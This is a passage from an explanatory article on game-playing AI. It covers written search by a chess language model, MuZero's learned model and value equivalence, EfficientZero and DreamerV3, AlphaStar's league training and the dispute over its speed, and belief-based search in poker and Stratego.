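| 100 simulations | 2,988 |
| 500 simulations | 3,131 |
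| 2,000 simulations | 3,209 |

Schultz and colleagues found that search helped in every game they tested, but by different amounts. On the ratings used within each tournament, 100 simulations added 68 points in chess and 244 in Connect Four. They suspect that the difference reflects how complex the games are, but they have not tested this.

The chess ratings in the table are estimates based on Stockfish's results in fast games, though the language model with search is too slow to play at that speed. The transformer of Ruoss and colleagues is rated 2,926 on this scale but 2,299 in the tournament they ran, so only rating differences within one test are informative.

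In internal search, the language model writes out the whole search as text. It lists the most promising moves, writes the position after each one, evaluates the replies and carries the best results back to the original position. Schultz and colleagues trained it to do this on example search trees that used Stockfish's evaluations. In one position, the model at first gave its highest rating to a move that did not win, but it found the only winning move after searching one step further along its three best moves.

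Playing strength rose as the model was allowed to write longer searches, up to four moves wide and two deep. Games were stopped as soon as one side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. The results therefore show that written search helps the model reach winning positions, but not that the model can reliably finish the game.

The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 computer chess ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, both with search. Researchers still use Stockfish to train networks that play without search. For example, the transformer in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) learned from Stockfish 17.

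## How does MuZero plan without being given the rules?

Throughout its search, AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to determine which position follows each move, which moves are legal there, and whether the game is over. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019; published in *Nature* in 2020) introduced MuZero, which replaces all three uses of the rules with a model it learns from its own games.

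MuZero still plays the real game, where it receives rewards and can see which moves are legal in the current position. But it has no simulator in which to try a move without playing it.

### Three functions

MuZero's model consists of three neural networks. The representation function h turns what the program has observed into a hidden state s, which is a large array of numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state s′. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and outputs a policy p and a value v, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

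s = h(observations)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

In Go, h receives the last eight boards and produces 256 numbers for each point on the grid. In chess it receives the last 100 positions, because some draws depend on the history of the game. In Atari games it receives the last 32 screens and the actions that led to them, and shrinks them to a 6-by-6 grid.

### One simulation

Before each move, MuZero applies h once to get the hidden state at the root of the search tree. Each simulation then follows the PUCT rule down the tree until it reaches an action that the search has not yet tried. There, MuZero applies g to get a reward and a new hidden state, without a board for the new position, and applies f to that hidden state to get the priors and value.

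For board games, the backup step works as it does in AlphaZero. Atari games award points along the way, so MuZero adds the predicted rewards to the value at the end of the path, multiplying each amount by 0.997 for every step it lies in the future. Suppose a path has two actions, the model predicts 1 point for the first and none for the second, and f gives the final state a value of 5. The second action then gets a value of 0.997 × 5 = 4.985, and the first gets 1 + 0.997 × 4.985 ≈ 5.97.

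Some Atari games have scores in the tens and others in the hundreds of thousands, which would upset the balance between value and bonus in PUCT. MuZero therefore rescales the average values in the tree so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the lowest is 2 and the highest is 8, an average of 5.97 becomes 0.66.

MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, the search can try them, but the policy soon learns to give them almost no probability because they never occur in the games it learns from. A simulation can also run past the end of the game, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

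### One training step

Suppose MuZero draws a stored game of Go and starts from the position before move 40. It applies h to the boards up to that point, then compares the predicted policy with the visit counts from the search that chose move 40, and the predicted value with the result of the game. Next it feeds the move actually played into g, without showing the network the new board, and compares the new policy and value with the visit counts for move 41 and the same game result. It repeats this until it has fed in five moves and reached the predictions for move 45.

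The loss adds up the errors over all six sets of predictions, with k running from 0 to 5:

l = Σ [reward error + value error + policy error] + c‖θ‖².

In Go, chess and shogi there are no rewards before the end of the game, so MuZero leaves out the reward error. In Atari, the value target is the sum of the next ten rewards and the search's value estimate for the state that follows them.

Training adjusts all three functions together. An error in the policy for move 45 leads to changes in f, in g, which produced the hidden state in five steps, and in h, which produced the first hidden state. This is how g can learn about captures. If move 40 removes three black stones, later searches may choose moves on the empty points, and the hidden state from g can help predict those moves only if it reflects the capture.

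### What the hidden state may leave out

The hidden state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and policy. The loss never compares it with a board, and it doesn't have to contain enough information to recover the position. It also doesn't have to match the state that the representation function h would produce from the real next observation.

Take two positions in noughts and crosses, both with X to move.

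| Position A | Position B |
|---|---|
| X O X | X X O |
| X O O | O O X |
| O X – | X O – |

Positions A and B differ on six of the nine squares. In both, X's only legal move is the bottom right corner, which ends the game in a draw. The right policy gives that move a probability of 1 and the right value is 0, so MuZero could use the same hidden state for A and B without error. It might also use different ones, since sharing a hidden state doesn't lower the loss.

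Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition of a model that is good enough in this sense. Let v be any function that assigns a number to each state, and π a policy. Looking one step ahead from state s gives

T(s) = the average of r + γ × v(s′),

where the average is over the actions π might choose and the states s′ that might follow, and γ is the discount for later rewards (0.997 in the Atari example). A model is value equivalent to the real game, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if it produces the same T(s) as the real game for every state and every pairing of a policy with a function.

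A model that merges positions A and B can pass this test if v measures the expected result. It fails if v is 1 whenever X holds the top right corner and 0 otherwise, because A and B then have different values in the real game. Each policy or function added to the test rules out more models. In a game with ten states and two actions, 180 free numbers determine the probabilities of moving between states. By Grimm and colleagues' bound, a test with two independent policies and five independent functions leaves at most 100 of them undetermined. If the test includes every policy and every function, only a perfect model passes.

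Grimm and colleagues compared models trained for value equivalence, which can ignore details the program doesn't need, with models trained to predict the next state. On simple tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole, the value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, relaxed the definition to require only that the model give the correct long-run value of each policy. Many imperfect models do this for all policies at once, and planning with any of them can find the best policy in the real game. They also show that, under mild assumptions, lowering MuZero's loss lowers an upper limit on the model's error by this measure. However, the guarantee of finding the best policy requires correct values for every deterministic policy, including ones the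 program has never played, and MuZero learns only from its own games. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) studies MuZero's way of learning a hidden state in linear systems, which are simple enough to allow proofs.

### Results up to 2020

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, although its network had 16 residual blocks and AlphaZero's had 20. For each board game, it used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training.

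In Go, the learned model also worked in searches much longer than those used in training. MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds. When given up to 10 seconds per move, it improved about as much as AlphaZero, which had the exact rules.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested MuZero on 57 Atari games. Researchers usually report these scores on a scale where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is a human tester's score. The leading earlier programs, R2D2 and LASER, did not use a model. MuZero Reanalyze is a variant that learns more from each game by searching old positions again with its latest network.

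| Program | Frames of play per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 37.5 billion | 1,921% | 4,025% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 2,041% | 4,999% |
| LASER | 200 million | 431% | Not given |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 200 million | 731% | 2,169% |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games. A few enormous scores, such as 28,487% in Time Pilot, pull up the mean, so the median is the better guide. Neither figure shows the games where MuZero failed. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 0 and the human tester scored 4,753. A player of that game must do many things right before scoring at all, and a program that never finds a reward can't learn where rewards are.

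For Ms. Pacman, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action without a search, but kept the network size and the amount of training the same. The modified program learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score, so MuZero's higher score did not come just from a larger network or more training.

### How accurate is the learned model?

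MuZero's scores show that the whole program works, but not how much its model contributes. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on its own, using 30 MuZero programs trained on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

A basic measure of the model's error is the difference between the total reward it predicts for a sequence of actions from a given state and the total the real game gives. In Cart Pole, for example, the program might earn a point for each step until the pole falls. If the model predicts eight points for a sequence of eight actions, but the pole falls after five points, the error is three, ignoring the discount on later rewards.

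Jinke He and colleagues first tested MuZero's model on the policy that had generated its training data, where it should do best. Its predictions were almost exact over a step or two but got steadily worse over longer sequences, even within the five or ten steps it had been trained to predict. MuZero's model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for its own policy.

Next they tried every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. The error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to grow clearer with more training, perhaps because MuZero's play became less varied and gave the model fewer unusual actions to learn from.

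Most of the unlikely sequences are bad play, so errors in predicting them might not matter. To account for this, He and colleagues saved each program at several stages of training and used the model from one stage to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same program learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because they tested only five steps ahead.

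These errors limit what a search can discover. If the model wrongly predicts that a better way of playing will fail, searching longer in the same model won't correct the error. To measure this effect, He and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search with the learned model and with the real game, each with and without MuZero's policy as the prior. They used random rollouts instead of the value network so that the network's estimates could not compensate for a poor model.

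| Game | Learned model, equal priors | Learned model, MuZero's priors |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far worse than search in the real game | Better than the policy alone with enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Better than the policy alone with enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | No better than the policy alone |

Even where the priors made search useful, it improved on the policy much less with the learned model than with the real game. The priors evidently do more than save time. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the priors keep the search near actions MuZero would normally take, where the model's predictions are more accurate. The penalty for departing from the prior, which AlphaZero's search also has, therefore reduces MuZero's exposure to its model's errors.

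MuZero can still improve well beyond its current policy, but only in stages. The search finds a slightly better action close to what the program already does, the program plays it in the real game, and the new data make the model more accurate around that action. The search can't find a policy that requires many unfamiliar actions in a row until the program has tried some of them in real play.

He and colleagues speculate that the model may help mainly by giving MuZero a richer way to represent values and policies, and less by helping it discover better plans. Their planning tests don't settle this, because the full program also uses its value network, and search with that network did substantially better than the policy alone in all three games. The policy alone picked actions at random according to their probabilities, which probably lowered its scores somewhat. The tests also don't carry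 over directly to Go or chess, where MuZero predicts no rewards during play. The long searches in Go worked well, but the priors guided those searches too.

### Learning from two hours of play

A model trained only to predict reward, value and policy needs a lot of experience, because each prediction carries little information. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, found that MuZero did poorly on Atari 100k, a test that allows 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. Their program, EfficientZero, makes three changes to MuZero.

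The first gives the dynamics function more to learn from. After predicting the next hidden state, EfficientZero applies h to the real next screen and trains the prediction to match the result. This target contains at least several hundred numbers, whereas a reward is a single number. The hidden state still doesn't have to record everything on the screen. In the noughts and crosses example, h could still give A and B the same hidden state, as long as g predicted that state correctly.

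EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps, rather than the exact step at which each reward arrives. In Pong, a player who stays still will clearly miss the ball, but it is hard to predict the frame on which the point will be lost. The total is enough for the search.

The third change deals with old data. MuZero's value targets include several steps of real rewards, which an earlier, weaker policy may have earned. When the data are older, EfficientZero uses fewer of those rewards and estimates the rest with its current model.

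EfficientZero reached a mean of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%, the first result above human level on this test. DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program, had reached 220% and 96% with 500 times as much data.

Robots need continuous actions, such as applying any amount of force to a joint, and a search cannot list these one by one. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) draws some candidate actions from the current policy and others from a flatter version of it that makes unusual actions more likely. It then compares the candidates using the search method from Gumbel MuZero.

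*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (July 2025) still named EfficientZero V2 as the best program on Atari 100k. A leader in 2026 is harder to name because new papers often compare different programs. *NASDAQ* (2026), for example, reports a mean of 93% and a median of 34% for its method, which learns without a tree search, but doesn't include EfficientZero V2 in its comparison. Averages above 100% also include games in which programs score far below people. In Alien, the best program in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) scores 1,205 points against a human score of 7,128.

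Researchers are also giving the hidden state more structure. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes COMET, a program similar to MuZero. COMET divides its hidden state into slots for separate objects and trains its model to predict the next state as well as reward, policy and value.

### DreamerV3 and reconstruction

DreamerV3 takes the opposite approach to MuZero on what information a model should keep. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) trains a model to reconstruct each observation from its hidden state, and to predict rewards and whether the game continues. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that this requires the hidden state to carry all the information in the observation. DreamerV3 would therefore need different hidden states for positions A and B, because it could not reconstruct both boards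 from the same one.

MuZero searches with its model before each move, while DreamerV3 uses its model during training to generate imagined sequences of play, from which it learns a policy and a value function. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this background planning. The sequences consist of hidden states, so DreamerV3 doesn't have to generate an image for each step.

| | Training targets for the model | Use of the model |
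|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | Tree search in training and play |
| EfficientZero | The same, plus the hidden state of the next observation | Tree search in training and play |
| DreamerV3 | Reward, whether the game continues, next hidden state, the observation itself | Imagined play that trains the policy |

Reconstruction gives the model plenty to learn from even when rewards are rare. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks using the same settings for every task, and it was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. But the model also uses capacity on details that don't matter. According to the survey *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), when researchers replaced the plain backgrounds of some control tasks with real-world scenes, a version of Dreamer without reconstruction did more than five times as well as the original.

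Wang and colleagues report that EfficientZero V2 beat DreamerV3 on 50 of 66 tasks with limited data. The two programs also differ in how they plan and learn values, so this result doesn't show that reconstruction, which DreamerV3 uses, is the worse way to train a model. Jinke He and colleagues suggest that reconstruction, or EfficientZero's comparison of hidden states, might help a model predict unfamiliar play when data are scarce, but they didn't run their tests on models trained in either way.

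## How did AlphaStar reach Grandmaster level in StarCraft II without tree search?

AlphaStar chooses each action by running its neural network once on what it can see and remember, without using a search tree to look ahead. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, report that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster this way, the highest of the seven leagues on the game's official server, Battle.net.

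### What StarCraft II demands

A match lasts about ten minutes, and each player takes thousands of actions without waiting for the other. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. Building extra workers in the first minute may not give a player an advantage until several minutes later.

For each action, AlphaStar chooses what to do, which of its units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that this gives about 10²⁶ choices per step, compared with at most 362 in Go. Much of the map is also hidden. Earlier StarCraft programs that searched had to rely on imperfect models of the game, whereas AlphaStar uses no model.

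### The network

AlphaStar's input is an overview map and a list of visible units and buildings, with attributes such as health. A transformer compares each unit with all the others. "Scatter connections" then place the network's description of each unit at its position on the map, so the network can combine information about units and terrain. An LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next, lets AlphaStar account for an enemy building it saw two minutes earlier.

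The network picks an action one part at a time, with each part depending on the parts before it, so it never has to list all 10²⁶ choices. If it gives "build" a probability of 0.5, then a particular worker 0.4, then a particular location 0.1, the whole action has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. To pick units, it uses a pointer network, which can select from a list of any length.

Vinyals and colleagues tested these components in networks trained only on human games, by playing them against the "elite" bot that comes with StarCraft II. A basic network won no games. Letting the network choose its own delays raised the win rate to 7%. Adding the pointer network raised it to 36%, then the transformer to 71% and scatter connections to 87%. Each figure includes the earlier additions, so the gain from each component might have been different if they had been added in another order.

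### Learning from human games

AlphaStar first learned to predict human actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. DeepMind trained one network per race, then trained each one further on 16,000 games won by very strong players.

The network received the state of the game and a summary of the strategy that the human player followed. The summary, called z, lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made and records which units, buildings and upgrades appeared during the game. One network can play many strategies when given different values of z. DeepMind left z blank in 10% of the training examples so that the network could also play without it.

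On Battle.net, these networks had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players, before any reinforcement learning.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if the game then goes better than a value function had estimated. AlphaGo's policy network was refined in the same way.

During training, AlphaStar's value function receives both players' observations. Suppose AlphaStar attacks in two games that look identical from its side, winning the first but losing the second to a large hidden army. Given only AlphaStar's observations, the value function would have to assign both states the same value, say 0, so training would strongly reward the attack in the first game and strongly penalise it in the second. Given the opponent's observations too, it might estimate +0.8 and −0.8. The results, +1 and −1, then differ from the estimates by only 0.2, so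 the hidden army has much less influence on what AlphaStar learns about attacking. AlphaStar doesn't need the value function to play, so it gets no hidden information during a match.

Vinyals and colleagues tested how much it helped to give the value function access to the opponent's information. They trained agents, each a single network with its own weights, against a fixed set of opponents. Agents won 82% of their games when the value function had this access and 22% when it did not.

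A good early action can also lose credit because of a later mistake. To address this, DeepMind added a rule called the upgoing policy update (UPGO). It follows the game forward from an action for as long as the agent's later actions are at least as good as expected. At the first worse-than-expected action, UPGO stops and uses the value estimate from just before that action.

Suppose the estimated values at four successive moments are 0, 0.3, 0.5 and −0.2, and the agent then loses. The third action was the mistake, since the value fell from 0.5 to −0.2. UPGO therefore gives the first action a return of 0.5, the value just before the mistake. This is higher than the estimate of 0 when the agent took the action, so training makes the action more likely. Using the final result instead would have given a return of −1 and made the action less likely.

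Much of the training data comes from slightly older versions of the agent, so a method called V-trace reduces the weight of actions the current policy is less likely to take than those versions were. V-trace alone produced a 49% win rate against the fixed opponents. A different way of training the value estimates raised it to 73%, and UPGO raised it to 82%.

### Why AlphaStar kept using human games

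AlphaGo Zero learned Go from random play, but Vinyals and colleagues thought this kind of exploration was hopeless in StarCraft. For example, an agent that has learned to fight with ground units has to make the right buildings, produce aircraft and use them well to discover a good air strategy. If it can do only the first part, it loses more games than before, and training steers it back to ground units.

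Reinforcement learning therefore starts from the imitation network and penalizes AlphaStar when its action probabilities differ from that network's. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appears in the analysis of AlphaGo's search. For some of the training, main agents also receive a summary z of a human strategy and get extra reward for following it.

In the next table, each row from the third onwards adds one use of human games to the row before it.

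| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| Penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| Human strategy summaries | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0, the built-in "very easy" bot scores 418 and the elite bot scores 603. The agent trained without human games was therefore weaker than the very easy bot. Reinforcement learning without the penalty added only 84 points to the rating from imitation alone, probably because the agents abandoned many human strategies before learning to use them well.

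Vinyals and colleagues ran these comparisons on one map, with both sides playing Protoss, and trained each agent for 10 billion steps, which takes about two days at the training speed they report. The results show that human games saved a great deal of training, but they don't prove that an agent could never learn StarCraft from scratch.

### How self-play can go in circles

DeepMind's October 2019 blog post on AlphaStar uses rock-paper-scissors to explain a problem with self-play. If an agent starts by always playing rock and trains only against its latest version, it learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Although each version beats the one before it, the fourth plays the same strategy as the first.

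StarCraft has similar cycles, because one army may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Vinyals and colleagues found about three million cycles among the Protoss agents from AlphaStar's training, counting only those in which each agent beat the next in at least 70% of games.

An older method, fictitious self-play, trains an agent against all its earlier versions equally often. After one cycle through rock, paper and scissors, the agent faces one player of each move. No move beats this group on average, so the agent gains nothing by switching. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mix of versions approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time.

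Fictitious self-play is slow, because the agent spends many games on old versions that it already beats nearly every time. AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses opponents according to how often the agent beats them. If x is the agent's win rate against an opponent, the probability of facing that opponent is proportional to

(1 − x)^p,

where a larger p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. An agent that is struggling can instead use x(1 − x), which favours opponents near its own level. With three opponents and p set to 2, the choices are as follows.

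| Agent's win rate | Equal choice | Hardest first | Closest to own level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents. They also measured forgetting by recording each agent's lowest win rate against any past version.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Win rate against the most difficult past version |
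|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hardest first | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hardest first | 1,540 | 71% |

Training against the latest version quickly produced a strong agent, but that agent typically lost to at least one of its predecessors. Training with the half-and-half mixture produced an agent that was just as strong and forgot much less.

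### The league

Past versions of an agent expose only the weaknesses that those versions happen to exploit. DeepMind therefore trained additional agents to look for weaknesses. Together with saved copies from earlier in training, which no longer change, these agents form the league. League training repeats four steps:

1. Each agent draws an opponent according to its role.
2. The agents play, and reinforcement learning updates the agent in training.
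3. From time to time, the league saves a copy of each agent as a permanent opponent.
4. Some agents then return to the original imitation network and start again.

Main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to use in real matches, and their weights are never reset during training. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against the whole league, prioritizing the hardest opponents. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and past main agents they can no longer beat.

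Main exploiters try to beat the current main agents. One might learn an early attack that a prepared opponent could stop but that beats an unprepared main agent until it learns a defence. Once the exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reaches a time limit, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to the imitation network so that it can look for another weakness. If the exploiter wins less than 20% of its games, it trains part of the time against older, easier versions of the main agents.

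League exploiters look for strategies that beat every agent in the league. They play against the whole league, hardest opponents first, and each has a 25% chance of starting again whenever the league saves a copy of it.

The league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each race. In the two-day tests, main agents trained without exploiters reached 1,540 Elo. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points means winning roughly 70% of games against the agents trained without exploiters. The same gap in chess ratings would mean winning 84%, because the two rating formulas convert gaps to win rates differently. Adding exploiters also made the league as a whole harder to exploit.

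The full training run produced almost 900 saved players. Each of the 12 agents used 32 third-generation TPUs for 44 days, or about 46 TPU-years in total. Playing a match takes only one consumer graphics processor.

### Results on the public server

In 2019 DeepMind entered AlphaStar in ranked games on the European server, using anonymous accounts and playing only people who had agreed to take part. Each final agent played 30 games.

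| Race | Rating after imitation | Final rating | Final wins out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 |

All three final ratings are at Grandmaster level, and on average they place AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of about 90,000 ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues also rated Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who worked with them on AlphaStar. The same calculation gave him a rating of 6,334, close to that of the best AlphaStar agent.

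The test covered only four of the seven maps then in use, because the game's publisher had changed the selection after training. AlphaStar's anonymity also failed for a time. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, players noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games, and replays from these accounts showed actions that would be extremely difficult for a human. DeepMind then began switching accounts.

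Opponents can't study a program's habits if they don't know they are facing it again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not measure how well AlphaStar would hold up under repeated play. Scientific American quotes Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, who thought AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen and was not close to world-champion level.

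### The dispute over speed and camera

The limits on AlphaStar's speed and view of the map were partly a response to criticism of an earlier version. In December 2018, that version beat two professionals 5–0, first TLO, who was playing a race he doesn't specialise in, and then Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the strongest Protoss players. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019. This version played only Protoss against Protoss on one map, and the professionals faced a different agent in each game. It could see all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera.

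DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions. Its January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, reports that the program averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. Five days later, DeepMind added that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

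Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined those bursts. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 495 actions per minute in its fastest five seconds, and MaNa averaged 615 in his. But MaNa was switching rapidly between groups of units early in the game without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar was directing individual units in a battle. In matches between professionals, Korzekwa found combat peaks mostly between 200 and 350, and none clearly above 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every win over MaNa, with perfect accuracy. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed.

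In the LessWrong discussion of *the unexpected difficulty of comparing alphastar to humans*, a former semi-professional player objected that people can physically click as fast as AlphaStar but can't decide what to do that quickly. On this view, AlphaStar's speed was part of its skill. Faster decisions may explain why AlphaStar was faster, but they don't show that its strategy was better. An agent that can control each unit perfectly in battle has less need to plan or scout.

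DeepMind had also trained a version with a camera. It performed almost as well as the whole-map version in DeepMind's internal ratings, but MaNa beat it in a live game on the day of the announcement. Korzekwa suspects that the main reasons were the extra work of managing the camera and only seven days of training. MaNa also found a clear weakness. According to a commenter on LessWrong, the agent kept chasing a flying transport with three units that couldn't shoot at aircraft, when it could have built one that could. The internal ratings came from games between agents, so they might not reflect a weakness that no other agent had learned to exploit.

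The Grandmaster version had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act, and it chose when to look again, waiting 370 milliseconds on average. Its peak action rates on Battle.net were well below those of human players. As Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute, compared with 165 for humans, but its maximum was 587, against 1,814 for humans.

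These changes addressed most of the complaint about the camera and part of the one about speed. DeepMind notes that one AlphaStar action can count as three on the game's counter, so 22 actions in five seconds could register as 792 per minute. The cap therefore did not rule out bursts faster than the combat peaks Korzekwa had found. TLO said that the new version felt fair and that its control didn't seem superhuman, although he was a consultant to DeepMind and so not an independent judge.

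Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents with different limits on how fast they could act. Halving the limit hardly changed the agents' strength, and removing it lowered their rating from 1,540 to 1,392. They suggest that faster agents spent more of their training on controlling units and less on learning varied strategies. So the Grandmaster version's strength didn't depend on acting as fast as possible, but these results don't show how much speed contributed to the wins over MaNa.

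The open-source project *TStarBot-X* later adapted league training for agents that play Zerg. Its 2020 paper reports tests against Grandmaster and Master players but no official rating, because the developers needed the publisher's permission to use the ranked server.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five also played a complex video game without tree search. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete, each player controls one character, or hero, and neither team can see the whole map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by OpenAI's Dota team, lists a match against the professional team OG among its tests. According to Vinyals and colleagues, OpenAI Five beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players. They note that it used a reduced set of heroes, simplified some rules, relied on hand-written code for parts of the game and did not have to manage a camera. OpenAI also designed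 extra rewards by hand, whereas AlphaStar's rewards came from game results and from following human strategies. This comparison comes from a rival laboratory, and the games differ too much for the percentages to show which program was better.

### Why hidden information breaks ordinary search

Search takes a lot of computation in StarCraft because the game is fast and offers so many actions, but hidden information makes search difficult even in tiny games. In Go, the value of a position under perfect play doesn't depend on how the players reached it. In a card game with hidden hands, the value can depend on what the opponent believes about the player's hand, and therefore on what the player would have done with different cards.

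In a simplified poker hand with one chip in the pot, Ann has a winning or losing card with equal probability, and only she can see it. She can bet one chip, and Bob can then call or fold. Ann always bets with a winning card. If she bluffs by betting with a losing card, she gains 1 chip when Bob folds and loses 1 when he calls.

Let q be the probability that Ann's bet is a bluff. If Bob calls, he gains 2 chips against a bluff and loses 1 against a winning card, so calling is worth on average

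2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1.

Folding is worth 0, so Bob should call if q is greater than 1/3. If Ann bets with a fifth of her losing cards, q is 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.17, so Bob should fold and her bluff is worth +1. If she bets with four fifths of them, q is 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44, so Bob should call and the same bluff with the same card is worth −1.

An ordinary tree search looks for the best move, but Ann has no single best move with a losing card. If Bob is folding, bluffing looks best, so she bluffs every time. Bob then starts calling, so she stops bluffing, and Bob goes back to folding. Rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of cycle. The solution is for Ann to bluff with half of her losing cards, which makes q exactly 1/3, so that calling and folding are equally good for Bob.

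It doesn't help to guess the hidden card, search as if both players could see it, and average over many guesses. In each imagined game, Bob would call if Ann were bluffing and fold if she had the winning card. With q at 1/3, this search would value his position at 2/3 of a chip, when it is worth 0. In the real game, he can't make the right choice every time because he doesn't know Ann's card.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) state in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the value of a decision in such games depends on the policies players follow afterwards and on the policies they used, or would have used in other circumstances, up to that moment. Those earlier policies affect what each player should believe about the hidden information.

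### Searching over beliefs

Poker programs made search work by including these beliefs in the position. In the example, a search can treat "Ann has bet, and the probability of a bluff is q" as a position. Its value to Bob is 0 if q is below 1/3 and 3q − 1 otherwise. In Texas hold'em, each player has 1,326 possible two-card hands, so the position includes a probability for each hand of each player, along with the public cards and bets.

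The program must work out the policy and the beliefs together, because how often Ann bluffs affects what Bob should believe when she bets. Poker programs usually do this by playing through the possibilities many times and raising the probability of actions that would have done better. The average policy over the repetitions approaches an equilibrium.

Libratus used this kind of reasoning to beat top professionals at two-player poker in 2017. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus made unusually large bets, called overbets, that were not part of top-level play at the time.

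In 2020, Noam Brown and colleagues at Facebook brought the approach closer to AlphaZero with ReBeL, which uses self-play to train a value network on positions that include beliefs. When a search reaches its depth limit, the network estimates the value of every hand a player might hold. DeepMind's Student of Games, published in 2023, combines a similar calculation with a search tree that grows one part at a time. It can play poker as well as chess and Go, where nothing is hidden.

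Sokota and colleagues point out that these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A computer can keep track of the 1,326 possible two-card hands in poker, but StarCraft has far too many possible enemy armies to list.

### Stratego

Stratego has the same problem but simpler rules. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so a program can't store a probability for each one.

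Like AlphaStar, DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash (2022) did not use search. It learned a policy through self-play, with a method designed to approach an equilibrium instead of cycling between strategies, and it reached the level of human experts. According to Sokota and colleagues, the best humans were still stronger, even though this kind of research had cost millions of dollars in computation.

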